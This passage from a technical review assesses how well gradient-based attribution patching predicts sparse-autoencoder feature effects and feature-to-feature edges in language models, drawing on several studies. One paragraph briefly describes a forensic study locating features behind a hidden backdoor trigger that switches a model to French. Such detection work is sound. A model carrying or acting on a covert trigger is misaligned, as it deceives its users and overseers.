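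This result supports using gradient estimates to list candidate features. It doesn't show that the list is complete, because none of the competing sets was chosen by activation patching. A set chosen that way might have changed the metric much more.

### Why the scores differ so much

The scores for GPT-2 Small are the easiest to compare, because Zhang and Wang appear to have used the same public release of SAEs as Guo and colleagues, at neighboring layers. The correlation is 0.9999 at layer 5 in one study and 0.94 at layer 6 in the other. The scatter around a straight line is therefore 1.4% of the standard deviation of the true effects in the first study and about 34% in the second. A difference between models or SAEs is unlikely to explain this gap.

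The size of the edit is a more likely explanation. If a feature has a coefficient of 5 on the clean input and 4 on the contrasting one, patching in the contrasting value moves it by 1, while zeroing moves it by 5. If the error comes from a squared term, an edit five times as large has 25 times the error and five times the relative error. When Guo and colleagues moved sets of features toward zero by varying amounts, the error at small scales grew approximately with the square of the edit in all four models. They also zeroed each feature at nearly every position at once, which combines several edits and lets them interact.

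This explanation still needs a direct test on features, since for attention heads, zeroing did not always give larger errors than using contrasting values. The two feature studies also used different tasks and pooled their data differently. Differences between prompts can raise a correlation computed across all prompts, just as differences between layers can raise one computed across all layers.

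Edit size also helps explain why the estimates for single features are so accurate in Zhang and Wang's test. In the same paper, attribution patching has an error of 42% for patches to the whole residual stream of GPT-2 Small, compared with 5% for attention heads. A single feature is only a small part of the stream, so patching it is a much smaller edit.

Even when the estimate for each feature is nearly perfect, the sum of these estimates, which is the estimate for the whole stream, can be far from the effect of changing everything together. When Guo and colleagues zeroed whole sets of features, interactions between features accounted for more than half of the error in Gemma-2-9B but not in the other three models.

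Differences between layers are harder to interpret. Marks and colleagues found the worst estimates in the earliest layers, while Zhang and Wang found a mean absolute error 14 times larger at layer 9 than at layer 5. These results don't conflict, because the error in Zhang and Wang's results grew mostly with the size of the effects. They attribute the increase to larger effects in later layers, and the correlation barely changed. Neither Zhang and Wang nor Guo and colleagues tested the first few layers.

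Edit size may also explain part of the early-layer problem in Pythia-70M. Marks and colleagues report the average number of active features in each SAE and the average sum of their coefficients. Dividing the sum by the number gives a typical coefficient of about 1.0 at the layer 0 MLP, where only five features are active per token, and between 0.1 and 0.3 at the other MLP layers. Because the feature directions are unit vectors, zeroing a typical feature moves the MLP output three to nine times as far at layer 0 as at the other layers. The same calculation shows no such excess for the early residual stream, so the problem there must have another cause, for example the number of layers that follow.

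Gradient estimates may also be unreliable in late layers. *LLM Forensics* (2026) looks for the features behind a hidden trigger that makes a model switch to French, and ranks them by the gradient of the French-versus-English logit difference times the feature's activation. It uses these rankings only to support evidence from ablation and steering. It cites layer 31 of an 8-billion-parameter model as a case where attribution must be distinguished from intervention. This is only one case, but it is a reason to check the top candidates even near the end of a model.

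### What is still unmeasured

The three studies directly compare gradient estimates with true effects in early layers, and for SAEs on attention and MLP outputs, only in Pythia-70M, which has six layers. Their results for the Gemma models and Llama-3.1-8B cover steering and zeroing features, but not replacing feature values with those from a contrasting input, which is the usual choice when a researcher has paired prompts. It is therefore unknown whether the low Gemma correlations would also appear in an ordinary circuit analysis.

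Features that are inactive on the clean input need a separate test, because the zeroing results don't cover them. Both Marks et al. and Zhang and Wang patched in contrasting values, which can switch such features on, but neither study scores them separately. These features could well behave differently, because an inactive feature always changes by its full contrasting value, whereas a feature active on both inputs changes only by the difference between its two values.

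The studies are also limited by the range of model sizes they tested. Researchers already extract features from models outside that range, such as Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial Anthropic model used in *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024). In addition, all the prompts in the three studies are short and have a single correct answer. The accuracy of gradient estimates could be quite different on long documents or open-ended text.

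The most important gap is recall. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* names sparse features as a target for future work because activation patching takes the most compute there, which is probably also why recall figures are missing. But Guo and colleagues' zeroing experiment already produced both the gradient estimate and the true effect for 43,484 feature–prompt pairs. They selected the features without using gradients, so the data include features with small estimates. Counting the pairs with a large true effect and a small estimate would give a recall figure for each of the four models, at least among features linked to the answer, without running any model again.

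## Why does the gradient estimate go wrong for some features?

The gradient estimate assumes that the metric changes at a constant rate as a feature moves from its clean value to its patch value. The estimate goes wrong when that rate varies, and for small edits the error grows with the square of the edit's size. This is why the estimates are accurate for most features but several times too small or too large for a few.

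### How the error depends on the edit

Write δ for the change in the activation x. For a single feature, δ = (f_patch − f_clean) v_i. A Taylor expansion, which approximates a smooth function from its derivatives at one point, splits the error into two parts. Zhang and Wang write it as

true effect − gradient estimate = ½ δᵀHδ + Φ(δ)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of the metric's second derivatives at the clean activation. Its entry in row j and column k is the rate at which the slope along coordinate j changes as x moves along coordinate k. If the curvature stayed constant, the slope in the direction of the edit would change by δᵀHδ over the whole edit. The factor of ½ appears because the slope would change steadily from its clean value, so its average change over the edit would be half the total.

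The remainder Φ is nonzero only if the curvature changes along the path. If L is the maximum rate at which H changes there, then |Φ(δ)| is at most L|δ|³/6.

For one feature, the leading term of the error is ½ (f_patch − f_clean)² v_iᵀHv_i. Halving the edit cuts this term to a quarter and the bound on the remainder to an eighth. The gradient estimate halves, so the relative error also falls by about half.

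In the earlier two-dimensional example, a feature with direction (0.6, 0.8) went from a coefficient of 3 to 0, and both methods gave −0.42 because the metric was linear. If the metric is curved instead, with H having 0.1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere, then moving x a distance t in any direction adds 0.05t² to the metric.

- For the full edit, t = 3 and the extra term is 0.45. The estimate is still −0.42, but the true effect is +0.03.
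- For half the edit, t = 1.5 and the extra term is 0.1125. The estimate is −0.21 and the true effect is −0.0975.

The error fell to a quarter, and the estimate now has the right sign.

The leading term accounts for most of the error in the only test on SAE features that separates it from the remainder. When Zhang and Wang added this term to the estimates for GPT-2 Small, the mean absolute error fell by 81.5% at layer 5 and 85.5% at layer 9. They also checked the bound on the remainder for attention heads, estimating L from three points on each path. This method can only underestimate L, but the bound still held for 82% of head–prompt pairs in GPT-2 and 95% in Gemma-2-2B.

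### Saturation and the linearization point

For larger edits, the shape of the whole response matters. Suppose a feature's effect levels off as its coefficient grows:

m(f) = 3f / (1 + f)

The slope of this curve is 3/(1 + f)², which is 3 at f = 0 but only 0.12 at f = 4.

- Setting f from 4 to 0 lowers the metric from 2.4 to 0, so the true effect is −2.4. The estimate is 0.12 × (−4) = −0.48, which is five times too small.
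- Setting f from 0 to 4 has a true effect of +2.4. The estimate is 3 × 4 = +12, which is five times too large.

With a threshold of 0.5, the feature is a false negative when it starts at 4. When it starts at 0, its estimate would rank it above a feature with a true effect of 10. The two cases have the same curve and endpoints and differ only in the linearization point.

The leading term approximates the error poorly for edits this large. At f = 4 it is −0.384, a fifth of the actual error of −1.92. At f = 0 it is −48, and adding it would change the estimate from +12 to −36. The square rule does hold for small edits on the same curve. Going from 4 to 3 gives an error of 0.030, and going from 4 to 3.5 gives 0.0067.

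Other shapes produce other errors. The curves below all pass through 0 at f = 0 and 2.4 at f = 4.

| Response | Edit | True effect | Gradient estimate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Levels off: 3f/(1 + f) | 4 to 0 | −2.4 | −0.48 |
| Levels off: 3f/(1 + f) | 0 to 4 | +2.4 | +12 |
| Starts flat: 0.15f² | 4 to 0 | −2.4 | −4.8 |
| Starts flat: 0.15f² | 0 to 4 | +2.4 | 0 |
| Flat at both ends: 0.45f² − 0.075f³ | 4 to 0 | −2.4 | 0 |
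| Flat at both ends: 0.45f² − 0.075f³ | 0 to 4 | +2.4 | 0 |

Attribution patching does not consistently underestimate or overestimate a feature's effect. If a feature is inactive on the clean input, attribution patching can give a false negative when the model responds to the feature only above some level, and a false positive when the model's response levels off quickly.

Experiments have found both kinds of error. For one of the overestimated edges in the docstring model, Syed and colleagues moved the activation from its clean to its corrupted value in small steps. The metric followed a curve that was steepest at the clean end, as in the second row of the table, and the other outlying edges behaved similarly. Zhang and Wang report that for attention heads in GPT-2 on the indirect-object task, the estimates tend to be too small for heads with large edits. KL divergence from the clean run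 is an extreme case of a response that starts flat, because its gradient there is zero.

A curve that bends downward throughout, like 3f/(1 + f), lies below its tangent, so the error (true effect minus estimate) is negative whether f increases or decreases. The estimate therefore overstates the importance of features that raise the metric and understates the importance of features that lower it.

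In *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, the errors of many heads or neurons on a single prompt share one sign. A single nonlinearity late in the model may help explain this. If every upstream component affects the metric through that nonlinearity, it gives all their effects curvature of the same sign. The paper doesn't test this explanation, but it does find that four components account for 80% of the error in GPT-2, and that the same components tend to be wrong in the same direction on other prompts of the task. Averaging over more prompts would not remove errors like these.

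Kramár and colleagues point out that even slight curvature can make the gradient estimate miss an important feature if the feature's effects along different paths nearly cancel. If a feature adds 1.00 to the metric directly and subtracts 0.90 through later layers, its true effect is 0.10. If the gradient overestimates the indirect part by 10%, that part becomes −0.99 and the total estimate is only 0.01.

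### Where the curvature comes from

Much of a transformer is linear, including adding a layer's output to the residual stream, multiplying by a weight matrix and reading off the logits. The nonlinearity comes from the attention layers, the normalization steps, the MLPs and, for some metrics, the softmax at the output.

An attention head computes a score for each earlier position and uses a softmax to turn the scores into weights that add up to 1. With two positions, the weight on one is an S-shaped function of its score minus the other's. If that difference falls from 4 to −4, the weight drops from 0.98 to 0.02, a change of −0.96. But the curve is nearly flat, or saturated, at the starting point. Its slope there is 0.018, so the gradient estimate is 0.018 × −8 ≈ −0.14, almost seven times too small. Kramár and colleagues trace many false negatives among queries and keys to this saturation.

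A small gradient in attention doesn't always mean an error, though. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, derive the slope of the output with respect to the score a_j at position j:

slope = s_j Σ_k s_k (g_j − g_k)

Here s_k is the attention weight on position k, and g_k is the slope of the output with respect to that weight. The result is close to zero under saturation, because either s_j or all the other weights are tiny. It is also close to zero if the positions with large weights carry the same information, since their g values are then equal. In Edin and colleagues' example, two positions have weights of 0.5 and identical values. Lowering one score moves weight to the other position, and the output stays the same. Activation patching of that score also shows no effect, so the two methods agree.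 Neither method detects that the two positions matter jointly, which is a limitation of patching one thing at a time.

The gradient estimate can go wrong when a feature affects two quantities that are multiplied together, such as the query and key in an attention score. In another example from Edin and colleagues, an input of 3 produces a query of 12 and a key of 15, whose product is 180. Setting the input to zero lowers the product by 180, but the gradient estimate is 360. It counts the change twice, as a drop of 180 through the query with the key held at 15 and another 180 through the key with the query held at 12.

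The overestimate is much smaller for a feature that contributes only part of the query and key. If the feature supplies a share p of each, removing it reduces their product by a fraction 2p − p², while the gradient estimate is 2p. For p = 0.1, the estimate is about 5% too large. The query and key in one score usually come from different positions, so this product matters most for edits at many positions, such as Guo and colleagues' zeroing. An edit at a single position still changes both factors of another product, the attention weight on that position and the value it multiplies.

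Many newer models, including Gemma-2 and Llama-3.1, also multiply two functions of the residual stream inside each MLP. This multiplication can't by itself explain the poor estimates for features in the Gemma models, because Guo and colleagues got accurate estimates for Llama-3.1-8B.

**Normalization.** Before each attention and MLP layer, and again before the logits, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its overall size. Changing one feature therefore rescales everything else. Suppose a feature contributes a length of 4 to the stream and the rest contributes a length of 3 at right angles to it, for a total length of 5. After division by the length, the feature's component is 0.8. Setting the feature to zero changes this component by −0.8, but the gradient estimate is only −0.29, because the division offsets most of any small change near the feature's original value. If the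 feature has length 1 and the rest has length 10, the true change is −0.0995 and the estimate is −0.0985. So normalization should be a problem mainly for features that make up a large part of the stream.

In a direct test on GPT-2 Small, normalization was not the main source of error. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, replaced LayerNorm's division by the standard deviation with a fixed scale at every layer, then fine-tuned the model until it worked almost as well as before. On 480 indirect-object prompts, they compared attribution patching of the residual stream in this model and in a control that had the same amount of fine-tuning but kept its normalization. They summed the absolute errors over token positions at each layer. Removing normalization increased this sum by an average of 0.026, with a standard deviation across layers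 of 0.082.

The removal clearly worked, since the error of a related approximation that treats the final scale as constant fell from 49% in the original model to exactly zero. Baroni and colleagues conclude that the errors probably come from other nonlinearities. The result weakens the case that normalization is the cause, although the fine-tuned model could have developed new curvature elsewhere to make up for the missing division, and the test covers only whole residual vectors in one small model.

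**MLPs.** A neuron with the common GELU activation function outputs almost zero for strongly negative inputs and passes strongly positive ones through nearly unchanged, and the function bends in between. Editing a feature shifts the inputs of thousands of neurons in each later MLP, and every neuron near its bend adds some curvature. These contributions can be positive or negative, depending on how the model uses each neuron's output, so they may partly cancel.

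The output softmax can make the estimate wrong when the metric is log probability, which depends on the logits of all tokens. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.99 and an edit lowers its logit by 5. The probability falls to 0.40 and the log probability falls by 0.91. The slope at the start is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, so the gradient estimate is a change of −0.05, about 18 times too small. A logit difference avoids this error because the shared part of the softmax cancels. The choice of metric may therefore matter most on prompts where the model gives one answer a very high probability.

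### Early features and large edits

A feature early in the model has more of these steps after it. GPT-2 Small has 12 blocks, so a feature in the residual stream before block 0 passes through 12 attention layers and 12 MLPs, while one before block 9 passes through three of each. This fits the underestimates that Marks and colleagues saw in the early layers of Pythia-70M.

Zhang and Wang also found that curvature is less stable in early layers of GPT-2. For attention heads, their median estimate of L, the rate at which the Hessian changes along the edit, falls steadily from 0.065 in the first layer to 0.0001 in the last. Gemma-2-2B has no such trend, and its medians stay between 0.0001 and 0.0009, although occasional estimates at layers 3 and 7 are much larger. Depth therefore predicts curvature only roughly, and it also matters which part of the model performs the task. On the indirect-object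 task in Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, the important heads with the most curved responses are in layers 11 to 15, where the circuit for the task is.

When an edit is very large, the model's output can change little near the start and end of the edit. In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) moved in 50 steps between the residual vectors of two prompts, taken at the last token after the first layer, and measured how far the model's final activation moved. For two sentences about a house that ended in "was very" and "was in", the output hardly changed at first, then jumped, then hardly changed again. The difference between the logits of the top two predictions followed a similar curve. For two sentences that ended in "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the change was close to linear.

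The jumps were sharper in larger models and after more training, and nearly absent in untrained models. They were smoother but still clear when Janiak and colleagues replaced the vector after layer 7 instead of layer 1. A gradient taken on a flat stretch would miss most of the effect of such a replacement. Janiak and colleagues saw similar behavior in several other model families but not in Gemma, so the flat stretches don't obviously explain the Gemma results either.

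Editing one feature usually changes the activation much less than replacing the whole residual vector does. Nanda noted that the approximation works reasonably well for small activations, such as the output of one head, and badly for large ones, such as the whole residual stream. Zhang and Wang report median errors in Pythia-410M of 45% for the whole residual vector and 4% for single heads, much the same gap as in GPT-2 Small.

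Accurate estimates for individual features can add up to an inaccurate total because the gradient estimate omits the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. If δ is the sum of the edits to 20 features, δᵀHδ contains one term for each feature and 380 terms for pairs of different features. Suppose the metric is s + 0.2s², s starts at 0, and each feature adds 0.1 to s. The gradient estimate for one feature is 0.1, and the true effect is 0.102. For all 20 features together, the estimate is 2 and the true effect is 2.8.

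- Adding one feature changes the metric by 0.1 + 0.002, so the estimate of 0.1 is off by 2%.
- Adding all 20 changes it by 2 + 0.8, so the estimate of 2 is off by 40%.

This is a bad case because the terms for all the pairs have the same sign. If they canceled, the error for the whole group would still be 2%.

The error can be large when a feature has an unusually large coefficient, since editing that feature alone can change a sizeable part of the vector. It can also be large when the model is very sensitive along the feature's direction. The leading error term depends on v_iᵀHv_i, so two features with equal coefficients at the same layer can have very different errors.

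### Local and network-wide curvature

Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error for MLP neurons comes from the network's response downstream of the patched component. They compared the curvature of each neuron's own activation function, which ignores the rest of the model, with the curvature of the metric across the whole network. In three models, the network-wide curvature was 2 to 66 times larger, and the correlation between the two was only 0.04. Using the activation function's curvature to correct the estimates left errors above 750%, far worse than no correction.

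The comparison doesn't fully support that conclusion. Write z for a neuron's input and a = φ(z) for its output. The chain rule gives

d²m/dz² = (d²m/da²) φ′(z)² + (dm/da) φ″(z)

The local curvature, φ″(z), affects the metric only after multiplication by dm/da, the slope of the metric with respect to the neuron's output. Zhang and Wang's formula for the local correction omits this factor. Because dm/da varies widely between neurons, the correlation could be near zero even if all the error came from the neurons' own activation functions.

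Other results in the same paper suggest that those functions matter a lot. In Pythia-2.8B, the median error is 35% for patching a neuron's input and 6% for patching its output, and the two differ only by the neuron's activation function. The 33% error in Pythia-410M, with a raw logit as the metric, was for patching the inputs of neurons in the last layer. No attention layer or MLP follows those neurons, so the error must come from their activation functions and the final normalization.

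Editing an SAE feature's coefficient f_i moves x along the straight line x + (f_patch − f_clean) v_i. Because x is linear in f_i, all of the error in the gradient estimate comes from later parts of the model. In this respect a feature is more like a neuron's output than its input, which may be one reason estimates for features are often so accurate.

The encoder's threshold (ReLU or TopK) adds no curvature either, because the patch overwrites the coefficient directly. Zhang and Wang mention the threshold as a possible additional source of curvature, but it can contribute only when a patch elsewhere changes the encoder's input.

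The threshold can still affect the error indirectly, through the size of the edit. With JumpReLU, patching a feature that is inactive on the clean input and active on the contrasting one moves it from zero to a value above its threshold. If the threshold is high, even the smallest such edit is fairly large, and the leading error term grows with the square of the edit's size.

### A reliability score

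Since the leading error depends only on derivatives at the clean activation, a researcher can compute it without activation patching. Zhang and Wang divide it by the gradient estimate to get a reliability score:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2 |gradient estimate|)

Despite its name, a high score means an unreliable estimate. A score of 0.1 predicts an error of about 10% of the estimate, and a score near 1 means that the error could be as large as the estimate itself. For a single feature, one factor of the edit cancels and the score becomes

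R = |f_patch − f_clean| · |v_iᵀHv_i| / (2 |g · v_i|)

The score is therefore high for features with large edits, high curvature or a small slope. Saturation typically produces a small slope, so the score helps find false negatives. The attention head L4H11, which attribution patching ranked far too low in GPT-2, has a score of 1.32.

Zhang and Wang tested the score on 3,600 estimates for attention heads and MLP neurons in Pythia-410M. Its Spearman correlation with the actual relative error was 0.48. The score detected estimates that were off by more than 50% with an area under the ROC curve (AUC) of 0.70, compared with 0.5 for random guessing. Flagging every score above 0.3 caught 89% of these bad estimates, but it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of the flags were correct.

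These figures suggest using the score as a yes/no warning rather than a ranking. They imply that about 16% of the estimates were bad and that 31% of the good ones were flagged. Recording only whether each score was above or below 0.3 would give an AUC of about 0.79. The reported AUC is lower, at 0.70, so within each of the two groups a higher score didn't make a bad estimate more likely.

The score did much better when Zhang and Wang split the components into quarters by the size of the edit or of the true effect, with an AUC above 0.97 in all but the lowest quarter for every model they tested. Relative error is unstable when the true effect is tiny, and components with tiny effects matter little to a circuit. A researcher can use the size of the edit to exclude some of them in advance, but finding the quarter with the smallest true effects would require activation patching.

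The score can also mispredict the size of the error when the edit is large. In the saturating example, going from 4 to 0 gives a score of 0.8, but the actual error is 4 times the estimate. Going from 0 to 4 gives a score of 4, but the error is 0.8 times the estimate. The predicted size is off by a factor of five in each case, but both scores are well above 0.3, so the warning is still correct.

More seriously, the score can miss a bend that lies entirely beyond the clean value. Suppose the metric rises by 0.1 for each unit of f, plus another 1 for each unit above f = 2, because a later neuron switches on there. Changing f from 0 to 4 has a true effect of 0.4 + 2 = 2.4, but the estimate is 0.4. The curvature at f = 0 is zero, so the score is zero too. Real activation functions are mostly smoother than this, but the same problem arises whenever the response is nearly straight around the clean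 value and bends sharply further along. The detection figures also cover only heads and neurons, so they don't show how often this happens with features or whether 0.3 is a sensible cutoff for them.

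## Does agreement hold for the effect of one feature on another?

Gradient estimates often fail to predict how editing one feature changes the coefficients of later features, at least when the later dictionary uses a TopK rule. They are much more accurate for the scores from which the encoder computes those coefficients. The errors arise because TopK selection can switch a later feature on or off after a tiny change in its score. Curvature, the source of error for effects on the output, matters less here.

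Researchers need feature-to-feature effects to draw the arrows in a circuit. Knowing that a plural-noun feature and a plural-verb feature both affect the output doesn't show whether the first activates the second.

### The estimate and its gate

Take feature i in one dictionary and feature j in a later one. Write v_i for the direction of feature i, J for the Jacobian (the matrix of derivatives) of the part of the model between the two dictionaries, and w_j for the row of the later encoder that computes feature j's score. To first order, editing feature i changes that score by

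score change = (w_j · J v_i) × (f_patch − f_clean)

The selection rule then turns the score into a coefficient. Its derivative is 1 for a selected feature and 0 for an unselected one, so the estimated change in feature j's coefficient equals the change in its score if the feature is selected on the clean run, and is exactly zero otherwise. Estimates of a feature's effect on the output don't have this problem because they don't pass through the encoder.

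Marks and colleagues score each arrow, or edge, by its effect on the output. With h_j for the later coefficient, their formula is

edge estimate = (dm/dh_j) × (dh_j/df_i) × (f_patch − f_clean)

Measuring the true edge effect takes two runs. The first patches feature i and records the new value of h_j. The second is a clean run except that it sets h_j to the recorded value.

The gate affects the estimate through the middle factor, dh_j/df_i. Suppose "The teacher" is the clean input and "The teachers" the contrasting one. A later plural feature is inactive on the clean input but can still get a large estimate for its own effect on the output, while every edge into it gets an estimate of zero. The circuit would then show an important feature with nothing upstream to activate it. Swapping the clean and contrasting inputs would make the edges reappear.

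Edges between residual-stream features in neighboring layers need a correction, because part of the effect passes through attention and MLP features that have edges of their own. Marks and colleagues subtract those routes, replacing the middle factor with

dh_j/df_i − Σ_q (dh_j/dq)(dq/df_i)

The sum runs over the features and error terms q in between. The gate applies here too, since dq/df_i is zero for every unselected feature q.

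The blocked effect still appears in the graph, because any change that the estimate leaves out of the reconstruction is included in the estimate for the error term. The total can therefore be right even when the graph attributes the effect of a feature that switched on to an error term, which nobody can interpret. Marks and colleagues published no comparison of estimated and true effects for edges.

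### A TopK example

Suppose the later dictionary keeps the two largest of three scores, and an edit to an earlier feature lowers the second score from 3.0 to 2.7. The gradient predicts all three scores exactly.

| Later feature | Score before | Score after | Coefficient before | True coefficient after | Estimated coefficient after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
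| Second | 3.0 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 0 | 2.7 |
| Third | 2.9 | 2.9 | 0 | 2.9 | 0 |

The second feature leaves the selection and the third enters, so the true change is (0, −3.0, +2.9), with length √(9 + 8.41) = 4.17. The estimated change is only a small drop in the second coefficient, (0, −0.3, 0), so the error has length √(7.29 + 8.41) = 3.96. The relative error is 3.96 / 4.17, or about 0.95, where predicting no change would score 1.

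Nothing in this example is curved, and the error doesn't shrink steadily as the change gets smaller, as a curvature error would. If the second score falls by only 0.15, the two features still swap and the relative error rises to 0.97, but if it falls by 0.05, they don't swap and the estimate is exact.

Averaging gradients along the path doesn't help either, because an average of slopes doesn't include jumps. As the second score falls from 3.0 to 2.9, the coefficient falls with it, then jumps to zero. The gradient is 1 before the jump and 0 after it, so integrated gradients applied to the coefficient would predict a change of −0.1 instead of −3.0.

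With a ReLU rule, all three features would keep their scores as coefficients and the estimate would be exact. A ReLU coefficient also rises from zero without a jump when a feature switches on. JumpReLU is in between. Whether a feature is active depends only on its own score, but its coefficient jumps from zero to the feature's threshold when the score crosses that threshold.

### How often the selection changes

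Li measured how often such swaps happen in five public pairs of TopK SAEs and one ReLU pair. Each pair has one SAE on the residual stream before a block of Pythia-70M or Pythia-160M and one after it. At each of 512 positions in ordinary text, Li set the coefficient of each feature selected by the earlier SAE to zero and compared the estimated and true changes in all of the later SAE's coefficients. Li measured error as the relative error from the example.

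One estimate keeps the clean run's selection, as attribution graphs normally do. Li's alternative, the margin graph, adds the predicted score change to every later feature, including unselected ones, and then applies the selection rule again. (A feature's margin is the distance its score has to move before its selection changes.)

| Model and layers | Rule | Ablations that change the selection | Median error, selection kept | Median error, selection recomputed |
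| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-70M, 3 to 4 | TopK, 16 | 84% | 0.739 | 0.121 |
| Pythia-70M, 1 to 2 | TopK, 16 | 74% | 0.803 | 0.073 |
| Pythia-70M, 4 to 5 | TopK, 16 | 89% | 0.784 | 0.106 |
| Pythia-160M, 6 to 7 | TopK, 32 | 89% | 0.774 | 0.032 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | TopK, 16 | 88% | 0.794 | 0.128 |
| Pythia-70M-deduped, 3 to 4 | ReLU | 69% | 0.075 | 0.022 |

On the TopK pairs, the usual estimate is only modestly better than predicting no change. When the set of selected features changes, the features that enter or leave it account for an average of 73 to 84% of the squared change in the coefficients. The coefficient of such a feature moves a median of 6 to 10 times as far as its score.

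The ReLU pair shows that crossing the activation threshold isn't in itself the problem. An ablation moves some feature across zero in 69% of cases, but those features account for only 5% of the squared change. The comparison isn't controlled, because the ReLU and TopK SAEs were trained differently. The ReLU SAEs also have about 87 active features per position instead of 16, so removing one is probably a smaller edit. Still, the ReLU SAEs' training settings match those that Marks and colleagues describe, so this pair is the closest available check on edges like theirs. It doesn't cover edits that use values from a contrasting input, and Li did not test a JumpReLU pair.

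Li proves that the recomputed estimate is exact whenever the block is linear plus a constant along the edit. Its remaining error, such as the 0.121 on the main pair, therefore comes from curvature. Li's check of the predicted score changes on a sample of ablations supports this. After excluding the largest edits, which made up 2 to 18% of the sample depending on the pair, the median relative error was between 2.6% and 6.4%.

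The usual estimate looks much more accurate for milder edits, but partly because its error is summarized as a median. When Li scaled a feature to 90% of its coefficient instead of removing it, the estimate's median error on the main pair fell to 0.017. About 22% of those edits still changed the selection. The median describes the majority that didn't, so it would be the same however large the errors were on the rest.

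The same effect explains a difference between layer pairs in Li's results. Pooled across scaling factors of 0, 0.5 and 0.9, the usual estimate has a median error of 0.564 on the main pair but only 0.247 on the pair at layers 1 and 2. About 57% of all edits change the selection on the main pair, compared with 49% on the other, so the median falls among edits that change the selection on the main pair but among edits that don't on the other.

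### Recomputing the selection

The whole selection has to be recomputed, including the cutoff. Li tested a version that uses every predicted score but compares it with the old cutoff. In the TopK example, where the old cutoff is 3.0, this version would correctly drop the second feature, at 2.7, but wrongly exclude the third, at 2.9, leaving a relative error of 0.70. On the main pair, the pooled error was 0.516 with the old cutoff and 0.033 with the new one.

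Every feature that enters is a false negative for the usual estimate, which predicts no change for it. On the public TopK pairs, the recomputed estimate found 82 to 92% of the entering features, and 80 to 90% of the features it predicted to enter actually entered. Simpler rules did far worse on the main pair, even when Li supplied the correct number of entering features. Picking the features closest to the cutoff was right 43% of the time, and picking those with the largest predicted score increase was right under 3% of the time. A feature can enter without its score rising much if it is already close to the cutoff or if a competing feature's score falls.

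More accurate derivatives help little without a new selection. Li tried a correction that recomputes the attention weights exactly and treats the rest of the block as linear. It lowered the main pair's error only from 0.739 to 0.731 with the old selection, but from 0.121 to 0.072 with a new one. Integrated gradients did better still when Li used them to predict the scores and then selected again. With five gradient evaluations per edit, the pooled error on the main pair was about 0.00003.

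Li also tested a rule for deciding which predictions to trust. It accepts a prediction only if the score is far enough from the cutoff, given an estimate of the curvature, and the edit isn't too large. None of the 668 million predictions it accepted for single-feature edits was wrong, but most features are nowhere near selection before or after an edit, so most predictions are easy. When the estimate predicted that a feature would be selected, the rule accepted the prediction only 32 to 57% of the time.

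For neighboring layers, a researcher may not need an estimate, because running one block again for one position takes little compute. On an A100 graphics processor, Li measured 2.9 milliseconds for 48 exact edits and 10.3 milliseconds for the recomputed estimate, including the time to calculate its derivatives.

### Several features at once

Removing several earlier features at once makes the edit larger, so curvature matters more. Li removed random sets of selected features from the main public pair and from a second group of TopK SAEs, which were trained for the study and select 32 features each.

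| Features removed | Public pair, selection kept | Public pair, recomputed | Public pair, integrated gradients and recomputed | Li's SAEs, selection kept | Li's SAEs, recomputed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.739 | 0.121 | – | 0.842 | 0.050 |
| 2 | 0.685 | 0.347 | 0.0004 | 0.770 | 0.287 |
| 4 | 0.613 | 0.425 | 0.0011 | 0.676 | 0.371 |
| 8 | 0.578 | 0.498 | 0.0034 | 0.590 | 0.405 |
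| 16 | 0.631 | 0.670 | 0.1237 | 0.551 | 0.458 |

The advantage of recomputing the selection shrinks as the set of features grows. On the public pair it disappears at 16 features, which is all that the earlier SAE selects at that position. The usual estimate mostly improves over the same range. This is probably because larger edits change the scores more, so jumps at the cutoff make up a smaller share of the total change.

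Selection also makes effects depend on which other features are present. Suppose a JumpReLU feature has a threshold of 2, and two earlier features each contribute 1.2 to its score, so its score and coefficient are both 2.4. Removing either earlier feature lowers the score to 1.2 and the coefficient to zero, so each has a true effect of −2.4, twice its gradient estimate of −1.2. If neither is present, adding just one leaves the coefficient at zero.

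*Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery* (2026) uses this kind of joint effect to criticize linking features in different layers when their directions are similar, a shortcut that takes even less compute. Two earlier features can together activate a later one even if neither has a direction similar to that of the later feature. Similarity also can't show that one feature changes another, or even that the two are active on the same tokens. The gradient estimate includes the computation between the layers, but when it is made for one feature at a time, it still can't reveal that two features are needed together.

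### A more favorable result across one MLP

Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025) report much better agreement in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*. They want each output feature to depend on only a few input features, so they train one TopK SAE on an MLP's input and another on its output, with a penalty that pushes most entries of the feature-to-feature Jacobian toward zero. The penalty is useful only if a small derivative means a small effect, so they test whether it does.

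One test in Pythia-410M subtracted 1 from an input feature's coefficient, which has a median of 2.5, and measured the change in an output feature's coefficient. The size of the change almost exactly matched the Jacobian entry in 97.7% of 10 million feature pairs. In a separate sample of 10,000 pairs, 88% of the responses were linear over the range of coefficients that occur in practice, and another 10% resembled JumpReLU, with a jump to or from zero.

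Most of the exceptions look like Li's leaving features. They form a cluster of about 2% of pairs, where the derivative is near zero but the change is large. Farnik and colleagues trace them to output features close to a jump, where subtracting 1 from the input turns the output feature off.

The two studies' results conflict less than they appear to, because Farnik and colleagues count pairs of features and Li counts edits. Each of Farnik and colleagues' SAEs selects 32 features. If each selected output feature had an independent 2% chance of switching off, an edit would switch off at least one of them about half the time (1 − 0.98³² = 0.48). The jump in that one feature's coefficient can outweigh the small changes in all the others.

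Several choices also make the test of the MLP easier:

- It samples only pairs in which both features are already selected. An output feature that switches on can't appear in the results, although entering features carry a third or more of the squared change in Li's TopK pairs.
- Many pairs probably have almost no derivative and almost no effect, because the training penalty encourages this. Such pairs count as agreement, just as inactive features do when they enter a correlation.
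- Subtracting 1 is usually a smaller edit than removing the feature.
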